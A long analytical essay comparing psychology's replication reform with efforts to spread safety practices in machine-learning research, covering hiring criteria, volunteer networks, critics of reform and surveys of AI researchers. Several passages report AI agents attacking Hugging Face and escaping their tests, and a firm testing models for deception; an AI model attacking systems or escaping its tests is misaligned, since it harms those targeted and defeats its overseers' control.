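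Two international agreements aim to change the criteria for assessing researchers. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) calls on institutions to stop judging researchers by flawed measures, above all the journal impact factor. Members of the Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) promise to plan reforms to their own procedures and to rely mainly on qualitative judgement. CoARA had more than 700 member institutions by June 2024.

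The German Psychological Society signed both and asked a task force how to apply them. In *Responsible Research Assessment I* (Schönbrodt, Gärtner and colleagues, 2025), the task force proposes hiring in two phases. The committee first scores applicants on the rigour of their work, including published data and software, and keeps everyone above a threshold. It then reads the shortlisted candidates' work and discusses it with them. The first phase is needed because a single German professorship can attract more than 100 applicants, and a committee that tries to read all their work will end up counting papers. The threshold resembles the entry standard that worked in the simulated lottery and has the same weakness, which is that applicants will learn how to score well.

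Changes to promotion criteria are better evidence of reform than signatures and plans, which are promises. *Mind the Gap* compared the criteria that promotion committees used at CNR, Italy's national research council, with the principles of the CoARA agreement. Open practices appeared in nine of the 385 criteria (2.3%) for judging the publications and other products of candidates for research director, and in 17 of 385 (4.4%) for senior researchers. These percentages show that most of the criteria did not reflect the agreement's principles. But one organisation can't represent all 700, and without earlier figures we can't tell whether the agreement had improved anything.

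### Competition and plans to share

Thomas, Bourg and Saxe (2025), in *Beliefs about social dynamics and open science*, found no link between researchers seeing their field as highly competitive and withholding their data, though one might expect such a link if careers are a contest.

They first developed a set of questions with 315 researchers recruited online. Eight of the questions turned out to measure a single belief, that the field is hierarchical and one person's success is another's loss. They then emailed 1,000 researchers in the science school of one American university, of whom 271 completed the survey. People who answer a survey about open science may be unusually keen on it, so for the third study the team attended 26 laboratory meetings at the same university and asked everyone there to take part. Of the 315 people present, 299 did. A journal had accepted the plan for this study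 before the team looked at the data.

The outcome combined researchers' plans to share their next manuscript, data, code and materials with how important they thought sharing was. Seeing the field as competitive and hierarchical did not predict this outcome in either study. The article plots these estimates without giving the numbers. It treats an effect as real only if its 89% interval excludes zero, and these intervals did not. In the third study, people who said they shared to cooperate with others were more supportive of sharing, but that link disappeared in a fuller analysis, and the abstract doesn't present it as a finding.

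Nearly everyone favoured sharing, so there was little variation to explain. The median answer in the emailed survey was 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. The team also measured plans, which take no effort to state, and did not check what people later shared. Even so, the result counts against the idea that researchers must see their field as friendlier before they will support openness.

Beliefs and motives play no part in the selection model, so researchers' good intentions are not evidence against it. A researcher may sincerely plan to share everything and still lose a job to someone who spent the time on another paper.

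The respondents misjudged one another's motives. They said they shared for the public good and to cooperate, but thought others shared because of requirements and prestige. Respondents were probably flattering themselves to some extent. Thomas and colleagues suggest telling researchers how much their colleagues actually support sharing, but also conclude that making sharing easier may be a better use of effort.

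### Career rewards in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers compete to get papers into conferences, often by beating earlier methods on a benchmark. A reviewer can compare two benchmark scores in seconds but would need hours to judge a misuse test. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) extends the selection model so that both authors and reviewers adapt. It draws on an old result in economics that if an employer rewards the tasks that are easy to measure, people neglect the others. A group that spends a month on a misuse test also risks a competitor posting the same idea first.

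Suppose that groups that test for misuse publish nine papers for every ten from groups that don't, and that each group's share of the next generation of professors is proportional to its papers. If half of all groups test at the start, then after ten generations the share would be

0.9¹⁰ / (0.9¹⁰ + 1) ≈ 26%.

The numbers are invented, but selection through students seems slow, because ten academic generations would take more than half a century. Machine-learning researchers change their methods much faster by copying successful groups. Imitation is therefore both the greater danger and the greater opportunity, since if a few admired groups visibly tested their models, others could follow within a year or two.

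AI may make publication counts less useful to employers, because a candidate can now produce papers without understanding them well. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026) models recruiters who can reward output, understanding or both. It discusses a proposal from theoretical computer scientists that committees read at most three works per applicant and hold blackboard talks to test technical depth. The proposal would also help safety, though it doesn't concern safety itself. If only three papers count, a researcher loses little by writing nine papers instead of ten to make time for a misuse test, so c for the test falls.

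Research on safety, as opposed to safety practices in other research, can earn prestige. ICML gave one of its 2024 best-paper awards to a study of whether debates between language models help a judge find the truth, and in 2025 ICLR honoured a study of why safety training is easy to undo. Companies also compete for well-known specialists. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable systems, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic the same month. His case shows that senior specialists were in demand, but it is weak evidence about the prospects of new graduates. It also shows that a company can hire people for safety without giving them what they need.

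Once safety work earns researchers credit, they have a reason to present other work as safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) examined how easily they could do so. It compared dozens of models' scores on benchmarks meant to measure safety with the models' general capabilities. Many of the safety scores had a strong positive correlation with general capability and with the amount of computing used in training.

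If a benchmark tests whether a model avoids false statements about medicine, a model with more medical knowledge will score higher, even if nobody has worked on its honesty. A developer could then train a larger model, report a higher safety score and present the general improvement as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues propose that safety research pursue goals that are measurably distinct from general capability.

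This rule works well for giving credit, but it is a poor definition of safety. A model that makes fewer medical errors because it knows more is still safer for patients. Strictly applied, the rule would also deny credit for methods that make models both safer and more capable, which developers would be most willing to adopt.

Models that score well on one measure published since then do not always score well on another. Google's newest models did much better on Gray Swan's benchmark for resisting hidden instructions than on its benchmark for cheating. If both benchmarks closely followed general capability, they would have ranked the models in much the same order, so at least one must be measuring something else. Finding out whether safety benchmarks as a group follow capability less closely than they did in 2024 would require repeating the original analysis on current models.

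In 2026, specialising in safety probably helps a career more than it once did, because of the grants, awards and company jobs available, though the advantage would shrink if the number of applicants grew faster than the number of jobs. Following safety practices while working on something else probably slows a career slightly, because the work takes time and employers rarely see it. Both claims are inferences from incentives. Career records would provide better evidence, for instance by showing what jobs similar doctoral students later got, depending on whether they tested the models they released. It would be quicker to count how many machine-learning job advertisements mention such practices, along the lines of Khan and colleagues' study.

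A department could also copy LMU Munich and ask applicants what they did to find and reduce harm from their models. Applicants would soon learn to write a good paragraph, as authors did for NeurIPS. The committee would learn more by choosing one of the applicant's released models and asking to see its test results.

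## Early-career researchers and volunteer networks

From 2016 on, psychologists who wanted change set up societies, reading groups and teaching projects without waiting for hiring committees to reward reform. The work was largely unpaid, and doctoral students and others without permanent jobs did much of it. Surveys of researchers give little support to the popular story that the young pushed the reform through against their elders, though the volunteers' role encouraged that story.

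### What the volunteers built

The Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science (SIPS) held its founding meeting in June 2016 at the Center for Open Science. Its members meet once a year, partly to start new projects together, and more than 200 attended the 2025 meeting in Budapest. According to SIPS (2026), the society also runs a journal, *Collabra: Psychology*, and PsyArXiv, a website where psychologists have posted more than 58,000 papers without waiting for journal review.

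After attending the 2017 conference, Christopher Chartier, an associate professor at Ashland University in Ohio, wrote a blog post calling for a "CERN for psychology", after the physics laboratory that many European countries share. The Einstein Foundation recounts that more than 100 laboratories asked to join within a month. They became the Psychological Science Accelerator, one of the largest projects to come out of these meetings. Its members choose studies together and each collect part of the data. Eftekhari (2026) reports in *2026-January* that in December 2025 they finished testing more than 20,000 people in over 30 countries for a study of how people treat members of their own group.

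According to the Psychological Science Accelerator's *About* page, every project must share its data, code and materials, and teams testing a hypothesis should write down their analysis plan beforehand. Anyone who joins therefore follows these practices at least once. It is less clear whether they continue when they return to their own studies. Membership growth also seems to have slowed, since the network had 2,468 members in 2022 and a later count was "2500+".

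ReproducibiliTea is a much smaller commitment. Sophia Crüwell, Amy Orben and Sam Parsons started it at Oxford in 2018 as a journal club where people discuss a paper on research methods over tea. They offered free materials for others to copy the format, and ReproducibiliTea now lists clubs at 126 institutions in 32 countries. The University of Geneva's *The ReproducibiliTea Journal Club* gives 140 institutions in 27 countries. Both figures overstate how many clubs are active, since the Bristol club is inactive and the Leeds club is on hiatus. The club in Graz, Austria, draws about ten people. If all 126 clubs drew that many, about 1,300 people would attend, across all disciplines.

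Volunteers at the Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training (FORRT) write course materials and research summaries for lecturers who want to cover replication. FORRT counts 647 contributors. *Towards a culture of open scholarship* explains that FORRT focuses on teaching because discussions of research integrity usually overlook how academics teach and supervise students.

To see whether such teaching works, Pownall, Azevedo and colleagues screened 866 papers and reviewed 36 of them in *Teaching open and reproducible scholarship* (2023). They had hoped to measure its effects but found so few experiments that they reported associations instead. Students who had encountered open practices in class tended to understand research better and to be more engaged. To their credit, the reviewers reported how weak the evidence was, even though many of them belong to FORRT.

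National reproducibility networks try to connect these efforts to universities and governments. The UK network supports ReproducibiliTea, and the Brazilian one trains researchers and works with policymakers. By 2023 there were networks in at least 20 countries. *Awareness and use of open research practices* (Pennington, Norris and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that the networks helped distribute, which asked 3,017 researchers in 45 countries about 11 practices. Eight of the practices had each been used by at least half of the respondents involved in an open-research initiative, such as a journal club. Among the other respondents, open-access publishing was the only practice that more than half had used.

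The gap is large, but it can't show that clubs make people keener, because people who are already keen tend to join them. Brohmer and Hoffmann's study of doctoral theses is a better test. Both of their departments had a local initiative, and the average study went from using about 10% of the practices open to it in 2018 to 36% in 2022. That is real progress, but well short of what one initiative's representative had estimated. Brohmer and Hoffmann suspect that organisers judge the whole department by the people who come to their events. Brohmer helps to run the Graz club, so he had no obvious reason to play down what clubs achieve.

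### Whether the young led the reform

Ferguson and colleagues found little credible difference in support for the reform between doctoral students and authors published in leading journals. If the young had driven the reform, one would expect them to support it more. The published authors had used the reform's practices more, possibly because they had more chances to. In Pennington and colleagues' sample, 57% of professors had shared data, compared with fewer than half of doctoral students. UKRN's *Open Research Programme Survey 2025 Report* also found higher awareness and use of such practices among senior researchers.

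These surveys all came years after the reform began, so young psychologists may have persuaded their elders by then. But several of the best-known reformers were established professors, including Nosek and Vazire, who co-founded SIPS. "False-Positive Psychology", the 2011 paper that simulated false findings, also came from established professors. ReproducibiliTea fits the popular story better, because early-career researchers founded it and still make up most of its members. The reform seems to have drawn much of its authority from people with secure jobs and much of its labour from people without them.

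### Time, judgement and supervisors

For *UK Psychology PhD researchers' knowledge, perceptions, and experiences of open science*, Pownall, Terry and colleagues (2023) asked 196 doctoral students what made it hard to practise open science. Lack of time came up most often, in 44 answers, followed by fear of judgement or criticism in 27. Some students worried that openness would expose weak early work. Only eight mentioned scooping, where someone else publishes your idea first. But 56 thought that open practices would make them more credible as researchers, and 29 thought these practices would help them find a job.

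About 47% of the students said their supervisors encouraged or required open practices, 28% called theirs neutral, and 26% said theirs discouraged the practices or disagreed with them. One student had assumed that everybody worked openly because their own supervisor allowed nothing else. Another described a supervisor who favoured openness in principle but not for her own data, and who did "a few dodgy" things with it.

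*A mismatch between open science practices and intentions in North America* (Alter, Crone and colleagues) surveyed 290 psychologists and found similar obstacles, including career pressure, fear of scrutiny and resistance from peers. These obstacles affected early-career researchers most.

A student with a hostile supervisor has a higher c in the adoption condition than a student in the same department without one, even if both hold the same beliefs about their discipline. Confidence may be part of the reason. In Brohmer and Hoffmann's data, more confident students used open practices more, and students whose supervisors had encouraged them tended to be more confident. The analysis was exploratory, so this is only a plausible mechanism.

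Reformers disagree about how much to rely on junior researchers. Toribio-Flórez, Anneser and colleagues (2021), in *Where Do Early Career Researchers Stand on Open Science Practices?*, call them crucial because they will be the future decision makers. *What senior academics can do to support reproducible and open research* replies in effect that waiting for them takes too long. Senior academics already supervise students, review papers, edit journals and hire, so open research can't become normal without them. It adds that senior academics face obstacles too. Grant applications and teaching fill their time, most guides address beginners, and a professor who sets stricter standards for juniors can seem to be making it harder for them to succeed as the professor did.

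The case for engaging senior academics seems stronger. Today's students will make the decisions only if they get permanent jobs, and the committees that fill those jobs mostly count publications. Still, support from above may not be what researchers feel they lack most. When Pennington and colleagues asked what would help, 28% chose support from senior researchers, while 52% chose incentives from funders, institutions or regulators. (The sample included professors, who have no supervisor to complain about.)

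### From advocate to editor

Reformers gained the most power by taking jobs that already had it. Vazire edited *Collabra: Psychology* before becoming editor-in-chief of *Psychological Science*, where she required authors to post their data. An editor can require data sharing from everyone who wants to publish in the journal, which reaches more researchers than persuading ten people in a journal club.

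Influence also ran the other way. Steve Lindsay edited *Psychological Science* when it began to require that authors share data with reviewers, and by 2026 he sat on SIPS's executive committee. That committee also approves the members of the board that sets PsyArXiv's policies. When the society advertised for a new editor of *Collabra: Psychology* in 2026, it asked applicants how their views aligned with its goals.

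Running an institution brings duties that advocates don't have. In August 2025, a flood of low-quality papers forced PsyArXiv's volunteers to check every submission before it appeared. Many papers that had been public became unavailable for up to several weeks while more than 100 moderators worked through the backlog. Even where reformers make the rules, habits change slowly. Ten of the 132 articles *Collabra: Psychology* published in 2025 were registered reports.

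### Training newcomers in AI safety

Safety advocates in machine learning have put most of their effort into training people. BlueDot Impact runs free online courses on AI safety and had taught more than 5,000 people by 2025. ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) brings around 30 people at a time to London for several weeks of programming, in which they build language models, examine their inner workings and write tests for them. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), the best-known fellowship, pairs each participant with an experienced researcher for about three months. More than 400 people had taken part by 2025.

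Many MATS participants stay in the field. In 2024 MATS published a survey of people from its first four programmes. Of those who replied, 78% were doing alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend), either in a job or independently. One person out of 72 was working on making AI more capable. Only 46% of former participants replied, and those who had left the field had less reason to. If none of the non-respondents did alignment research, the true share would be 0.78 × 0.46, or about 36%. Even that would be a good result for a three-month programme, though MATS selects people who already want such a career.

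This may or may not change the habits of other machine-learning researchers. Optimists expect graduates to carry what they learned into AI companies, government institutes and universities, where colleagues will see them testing models and start doing the same. Outsiders can also use ARENA's course materials, which are free online, and a former MATS participant co-founded Apollo Research, which tests leading developers' models for deception. A few hundred trained people could have a large influence if they work where the most capable models are built.

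The pessimistic view is that the programmes create a separate community, with its own funders, forums and job market. MATS's total intake is tiny compared with the more than 20,000 papers that ICML received in 2026. Training may even remove careful people from ordinary research. If the student who worries most about misuse leaves the protein-design group for a safety fellowship, the group loses the person most likely to insist on a test.

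The programmes are good at supplying safety specialists, but there is little evidence that they spread safety practices to anyone else. In psychology, by contrast, someone who joins a ReproducibiliTea club stays in the same department and goes on studying memory or depression. Student safety groups in machine learning, at universities such as MIT and Stanford, come closer to this, but they too serve partly as a route into safety careers. A club for people who intend to stay in computer vision or robotics could meet once a month and test one member's model before its release.

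Such a club would run into familiar complaints. Chakravorti, Gautam and Rajtmajer (2025) interviewed 18 early-career researchers in human-computer interaction, a neighbouring field, about open science. The interviewees too described a lack of incentives and cultural resistance.

### Pressure from company staff

Employees of AI companies have a form of influence that no psychologist has, because their employers can't build models without them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated him, and he was back within days.

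Both cases offer safety advocates only limited encouragement. Google dropped its promise on weapons in 2025. OpenAI's staff defeated a board legally bound to the company's mission of benefiting humanity, so employee power can also weaken a check on a company.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to provide a way to raise concerns anonymously, and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other routes fail. They were asking for permission to speak, which is a much earlier step than asking for a particular test or delay.

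By late 2026 the doubts concerned the models themselves. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and several feared that executives would put profit first.

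OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Anthropic is right about internal models, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face had never been released. But neither company said how many of its staff shared the doubts, and Mills could not count them. Two dozen sources are enough to show that there is a serious dispute, but "many employees" could mean a tenth of the researchers or most of them.

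### What speaking up can cost

A junior psychologist who works openly risks losing time and annoying a supervisor, and may attract harsh criticism online. These setbacks can be serious for someone who needs one more paper and a good reference. But junior psychologists can usually act alone, since anyone can preregister their own study, and they can support complaints about the discipline with published evidence.

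A researcher at a company can't stop a model's release alone, and evidence that the model is unsafe is usually confidential. Researchers who reveal it may lose their jobs and be sued. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI dropped its threat to take the shares after the threat became public. When Kokotajlo and others published an open letter that June, all four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

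In other respects, an AI company's employee is safer than a doctoral student. A well-known AI researcher can find another job within weeks, as Jan Leike did, while a student who falls out with a supervisor may have nowhere to go. Since January 2026, California law has protected some staff of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but no comparable law protects a student whose supervisor dislikes preregistration.

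Because speaking up is risky, employees may also misjudge one another's views. A researcher who doubts that a model is safe may stay silent, thinking few colleagues agree. Before each major release, companies could anonymously poll their research staff and publish the share who think the model is safe enough.

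## Resistance to the reforms and to safety requirements

Many psychologists openly opposed the reform. Some denied that the discipline had a crisis, while others objected to the reformers' manners or doubted their remedies. A larger number said they agreed with the reform but carried on as before. Researchers who object to safety requirements in machine learning use some of the same arguments, but they also disagree with safety advocates about which harms matter.

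### Disputing the failure rate

Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016) made the most serious attempt to show that psychology had no crisis. *Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”* gave three arguments against the 2015 project, in which fewer than half of 100 replications had succeeded.

Their first argument concerned random error. The replicators had sometimes changed the participants or the procedure. In one case, the original researchers asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while the replicators asked Americans to imagine those of a honeymoon. To estimate how many true effects would fail to replicate after changes like this, Gilbert and colleagues used Many Labs, in which 36 laboratories had repeated the same 16 studies. They treated each laboratory's result in turn as the original and found that the other laboratories' results fell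 within its 95% confidence interval 65.5% of the time. By this estimate, about 34 of 100 replications should fail even if every original effect is real.

Their second argument was that the 2015 project had attempted to replicate each study only once. By the confidence-interval test, 47% of its replications succeeded. Many Labs pooled the data from all its laboratories and reported a success rate of 85%, but the rate would have been only 34% if it had judged each attempt separately.

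Finally, they argued that the changes had biased the replications towards failure. The replication teams had asked the original authors beforehand whether they endorsed the plan for repeating their study. Endorsed replications succeeded 59.7% of the time, and the rest 15.4%. The first figure is close to 65.5%, so Gilbert and colleagues concluded that the project had produced no evidence of a crisis.

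Nosek and 43 others replied in *Response to Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”* (Anderson, Bahník and colleagues, 2016). Their best point was that 83% of the replications in the 2015 project found a smaller effect than the original. Random error would be expected to make only about half of them smaller, and when two laboratories in Many Labs disagreed, the second found a smaller effect about half the time. They also noted that the original authors had recommended or endorsed three of the six changes that Gilbert and colleagues singled out, and that a fourth study had replicated.

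Another possible explanation for the endorsement figures is that authors who doubted their own findings were less willing to endorse a replication. Of the 29 studies without an endorsement, 18 lacked one because the authors did not reply.

Anderson and colleagues conceded that neither optimism nor pessimism was yet warranted. In *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment*, Gilbert and colleagues said they were delighted to hear that the data did not justify pessimism.

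A reader in 2016 could reasonably have sided with either team. The argument about endorsement implied that the failed studies would replicate under better plans. Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020) tested this on ten studies whose original authors had expressed concerns about the replication. They revised the plans, had experts review them, and ran both the old and the new versions in several laboratories, with a median of about 1,280 participants per study. The median correlation was 0.04 with the old plans and 0.05 with the revised ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies.

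The objection should have been strongest for these ten studies, although they can't explain every other failed replication. The denial became much less convincing after that. It had still improved the reform by leading replicators to test whether expert review of their plans made a difference.

### Hidden conditions

A milder view is that failed replications are normal. Vazire quotes Susan Fiske and two colleagues, who wrote in 2016 that a failed replication "is an opportunity to find limiting conditions and contextual effects". On this view, the original study and the replication can both be correct, because the effect depends on something that differed between them.

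*The Impact of Complexity on Methods and Findings in Psychological Science* argues that psychologists should expect less consistent findings than physicists, who often study strong relationships that hold everywhere, because the causes of human behaviour are numerous, weak and changeable. *Replication Requires Psychological Rather than Statistical Hypotheses* discusses the claim that rapid eye movements help people recall words. It argues that replicators who failed to find the effect had neglected conditions that they could have identified as important from existing theories.

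The eye-movement case is the strongest form of the argument because its conditions are specified and derived from theory. Most appeals to hidden conditions come after a replication fails and could excuse any result. They also weaken the original claim. If an effect appears only among American students in a particular kind of room, the article should not have described it as a fact about people.

A second Many Labs project tested how much context matters by repeating 28 findings with 15,305 participants in 36 countries. According to *Kinds of Replication*, 15 of the findings replicated, and whether an effect appeared mostly did not depend on where the team ran the study. Effect sizes varied somewhat, mainly among the larger effects. Kunert (2016), in *Internal conceptual replications do not increase independent replication success*, reports that findings shown more than once in the original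 article did no better when others repeated them. This is a problem for the hidden-conditions view, because an effect that had already survived some variation should have been more likely to replicate.

Context surely matters for some effects, and a psychologist can still propose a hidden condition and test it. But hidden conditions have become much harder to use as a general explanation for failed replications.

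### Tone and power

In September 2016, a draft magazine column by Fiske, a former president of the Association for Psychological Science (APS), leaked onto social media. In it, Fiske accused online critics of attacking researchers' careers and, as Discover reported, called some of their behaviour "methodological terrorism".

The complaint behind the insult was reasonable. A journal gives researchers who are criticised an editor, a chance to reply and some protection from abuse. A blog may offer none of these, and a junior researcher can't easily answer ten hostile posts in a week. Uncommon Ground (2016) summarises Fiske's preference as private peer review or moderated exchanges.

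The statistician Andrew Gelman answered in *what has happened down here is the winds have changed* (2016). He compared criticism to finding a bug in a colleague's program, which makes the critic a collaborator. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni went further, as the title of *There is no "tone" problem in psychology* (2016) suggests. The reformers also used blogs because journals had often been unwilling to publish failed replications. The defenders could be rude too. Vazire's slides list names people had called the critics, including "human scum", "second-stringers" and "accuracy fetishists".

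The treatment of Amy Cuddy, then at Harvard Business School, is the best evidence for Fiske's side. In 2010 Cuddy and two colleagues reported that, in an experiment with 42 people, holding an expansive "power pose" changed hormone levels and made people feel more powerful. Her TED talk on power posing became one of the most popular. In 2015 another team tested 200 people and found that the pose made them feel more powerful but did not affect their hormones or behaviour. Dana Carney, the original article's first author, announced in 2016 that she no longer believed the effects were real. Cuddy endured years of online criticism, some of it abusive and personal, and left Harvard's tenure track in 2017.

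The critics were right about the hormones, and a claim that had reached millions of people needed public correction. But hundreds of psychologists had run small, flexible studies, and abusing one of those psychologists corrected nothing. The abuse also gave others a reason to fear openness, which adds to c in the adoption condition.

When APS published the column, the association's president, Susan Goldin-Meadow, wrote in an introduction that Fiske did not intend it as an attack on open science. The dispute then faded, partly because some of the critics became editors. According to Replication Index, a blog still critical of the reform, the heated debates on social media are over.

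A different complaint about power lasted longer. Vazire and Nosek summarise several criticisms from a collection they edited. One article faulted the reform for doing too little for diversity, concentrating on research-intensive universities, and favouring a narrow range of topics and designs. Another argued that the reformers misunderstood expertise. Global projects such as the Psychological Science Accelerator partly answer the complaint about exclusion, because a small university can contribute data to a large study. But they don't address the narrow range of topics and designs, since the Accelerator also runs mostly studies that many laboratories can repeat in the same way.

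### Doubts about the remedies

Some of the best criticism came from people who wanted better research but thought the reformers had chosen the wrong tools. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi and colleagues (2020) criticize two arguments for preregistration. The stronger argument is that it solves statistical problems, such as false findings from running many tests. They reply that a test is only as informative as the link between the statistical model and the theory. The weaker argument is that preregistration makes researchers think harder. Szollosi and colleagues see little reason to expect it to produce better theories.

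Suppose a psychologist believes hunger makes people selfish. She preregisters an experiment in which hungry and well-fed participants divide ten dollars with a stranger. Preregistration stops her from switching to another measure. But the theory doesn't specify how hungry people must be or how much less they should give, so she could explain away a negative result, and a positive one would fit many other theories.

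*Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*, by Nosek and colleagues, defends a more modest benefit: readers can tell planned analyses from unplanned ones. The defence is good, but it concedes that preregistration doesn't supply a theory. Lakens (2025), in slides from a talk, is less patient with the critics. He quotes a description of most of their objections as "half-baked" and complains that they contradict one another, but one of them may still be right.

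In *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021) accuse the reformers of the same faults the reformers found in psychologists, including making bold claims without enough evidence. They argue that a sound proposal should define its terms, state its assumptions and prove or simulate its result before it becomes a policy, but that most reforms skipped these steps and went straight from an informal idea to a policy.

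Replication does not always separate true findings from false ones. A replication with only a 40% chance of detecting a true effect will usually miss it, and a false finding can replicate every time if each team copies the same flaw in the experiment.

They also list good research that nobody can repeat, such as clinical case reports and studies in which the researcher lives among the people studied. An ethnographer who spends a year in a village can't preregister what will happen, and posting her notes could expose the villagers. Even some quantitative work fits the reforms badly. The Psychonomic Society's *Prediction, pre-specification and transparency* presents the reservations of a researcher who builds computer models of learning and reasoning.

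Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, a leading advocate of preregistration, replied in *The Torture of Straw Men*, a post on Bayesian Spectacles, that the critics had refuted claims nobody held. He considers replication only one cornerstone of science, since astronomers can't rerun the motion of the planets. He thought the reform's real principles, such as transparency, were almost too obvious to need proof. He also recalled doctoral students who left academia because others judged them poor experimenters when they could not reproduce nonexistent effects. But he granted that the reformers could have been more nuanced, and he rewrote the post after readers found the first version needlessly confrontational.

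A requirement that takes weeks of work needs some evidence of benefit, even if Wagenmakers is right that no theorem is needed to justify honesty about one's analysis. Lakens has said that he doesn't expect evidence to convince him that reform is improving science, and that this is not a problem. Kevin Munger objects that Lakens's reforms embody a political ideology rather than being "value free", as Lakens claims. One can reject Munger's objection and still think that researchers who ask whether a time-consuming rule works deserve a better answer than Lakens's.

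These criticisms helped the reform the most. Devezer co-wrote the critique that preceded the retraction of the best-known study claiming that the reforms worked. Advocates now make narrower claims for preregistration. *Psychological Science* grants exemptions from data sharing to protect participants, which partly answers the objection about qualitative work. No journal rule has solved the problem of weak theory.

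### Agreement without compliance

Most psychologists never wrote a critique of the reforms. They approved of open data in surveys but offered their own data "upon request", which often meant that nobody could get them. Following the reforms takes time that a hiring committee may never reward. In a survey of 288 researchers that Lakens cites, about 62% had preregistered a study, and they named time as the main obstacle.

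Replication Index argues that reformers have been too gentle with such people. It compares selective reporting to doping in sport, which officials punish, and points out that medical researchers get no badge for registering a trial because they can't publish without registering. The blogger has a grievance, since Vazire's journal declined his study of whether preregistered articles are better. But the evidence from journals largely supports him, because requirements with checks changed more than encouragement did.

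This kind of resistance has outlasted the others. Reformers could answer Gilbert's criticism with an experiment, but when colleagues already agree with them, there is no argument to refute.

### What AI researchers think about risk

Safety advocates in machine learning need to know whether they face disagreement or inaction. Survey results on this are confusing, partly because the surveys used different questions.

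Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a recent survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. How well this represents the field depends on who received the survey and who chose to answer.

A larger survey of AI researchers, presented in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), found less worry. Of the 4,260 respondents, 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw about as many of each, and 9% saw more risks (Tech Brew, 2025). The team also asked respondents what worried them most and sorted the replies by hand. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a threat to human existence was not the main worry. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI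 Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) puts the share with that worry at 3%.

In 2023, the research group AI Impacts emailed a survey to researchers who had published at leading conferences and in leading journals. It reached 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. In one version of a question, the group asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control over our future. The 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

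With a response rate of 15%, the people who stayed silent matter a great deal. If half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more, they make up

0.15 × 0.5 = 7.5%

of everyone the survey reached. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 7.5%, if no silent researcher agreed, to 92.5%, if they all did. Both extremes are implausible, but self-selection can change such figures enormously. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to the audience of a talk at Harvard, and the median answer before the event was about 50%.

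These results contradict one another less than they seem to. A researcher could name misinformation as her main worry, put the chance of extinction at 5%, and favour a slowdown because 5% is high for a risk that severe. The dates also matter, because O'Donovan and colleagues collected answers in the summer of 2024, before AI companies released models that reason at length and two years before AI agents escaped from their tests.

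None of these questions measures support for a particular safety practice. The closest evidence comes from Severin Field's survey of 111 experts. Intelligibberish reports that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that systems with very different goals may all seek power or resources. Broad agreement with little knowledge of the subject looks a lot like passive resistance in psychology, although a sample this small could easily be unrepresentative of the wider field.

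### Objections to safety requirements

The simplest objection comes from theorists. A mathematician who proves that a training method reaches a solution faster has no model to test and no particular users to worry about, so a compulsory paragraph on social impact produces filler. This is a good objection to a rule for every paper, but it has little force against a rule for everyone who releases a capable model, because the theorist would be exempt. A general method that makes every later model cheaper to train, including harmful ones, is a harder case. Its inventor can't test all of those models, so the duty to test has to fall on the people who build them.

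Reviewers may also lack the expertise to enforce a rule. Someone who understands image recognition can't necessarily judge whether a protein model would help someone make a poison. Conferences can call in specialists, but specialists are scarce. ICLR received 1,100 papers with an ethics flag in 2026, and reviewing each for two hours would take specialists 2,200 hours. It would be more practical for specialists to write a standard test and for ordinary reviewers to check that authors ran it and reported the score. This would encourage some authors to comply in form only, which was a common response to ethics flags, so someone would still have to inspect a sample of the tests.

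Large companies can afford to comply with rules more easily than smaller competitors can. A $10,000 test would add 20% to the cost of a $50,000 university project, but only 0.01% to the cost of a $100 million training run. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), from the advocacy group AIPI, includes a related argument from opponents of regulation, who say that AI lets small businesses work on a scale once reserved for large ones and that premature rules would forfeit this gain. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, has accused some large companies of stoking fear of AI to hold back open-source competitors.

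The companies' recent behaviour is consistent with both this suspicion and a more generous reading. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that leading developers wanted a slowdown, and that OpenAI had paused some of its own work after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The pause fits the more generous reading better, because a company that wanted only to burden its rivals would have had no reason to pause any of its own work.

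Whatever the companies' motives, the cost of testing is a real problem for small projects. Shared software and a funder that pays for the computing would make the test free for them. This is a better solution than exempting them, because even a small model can be dangerous if it designs toxins.

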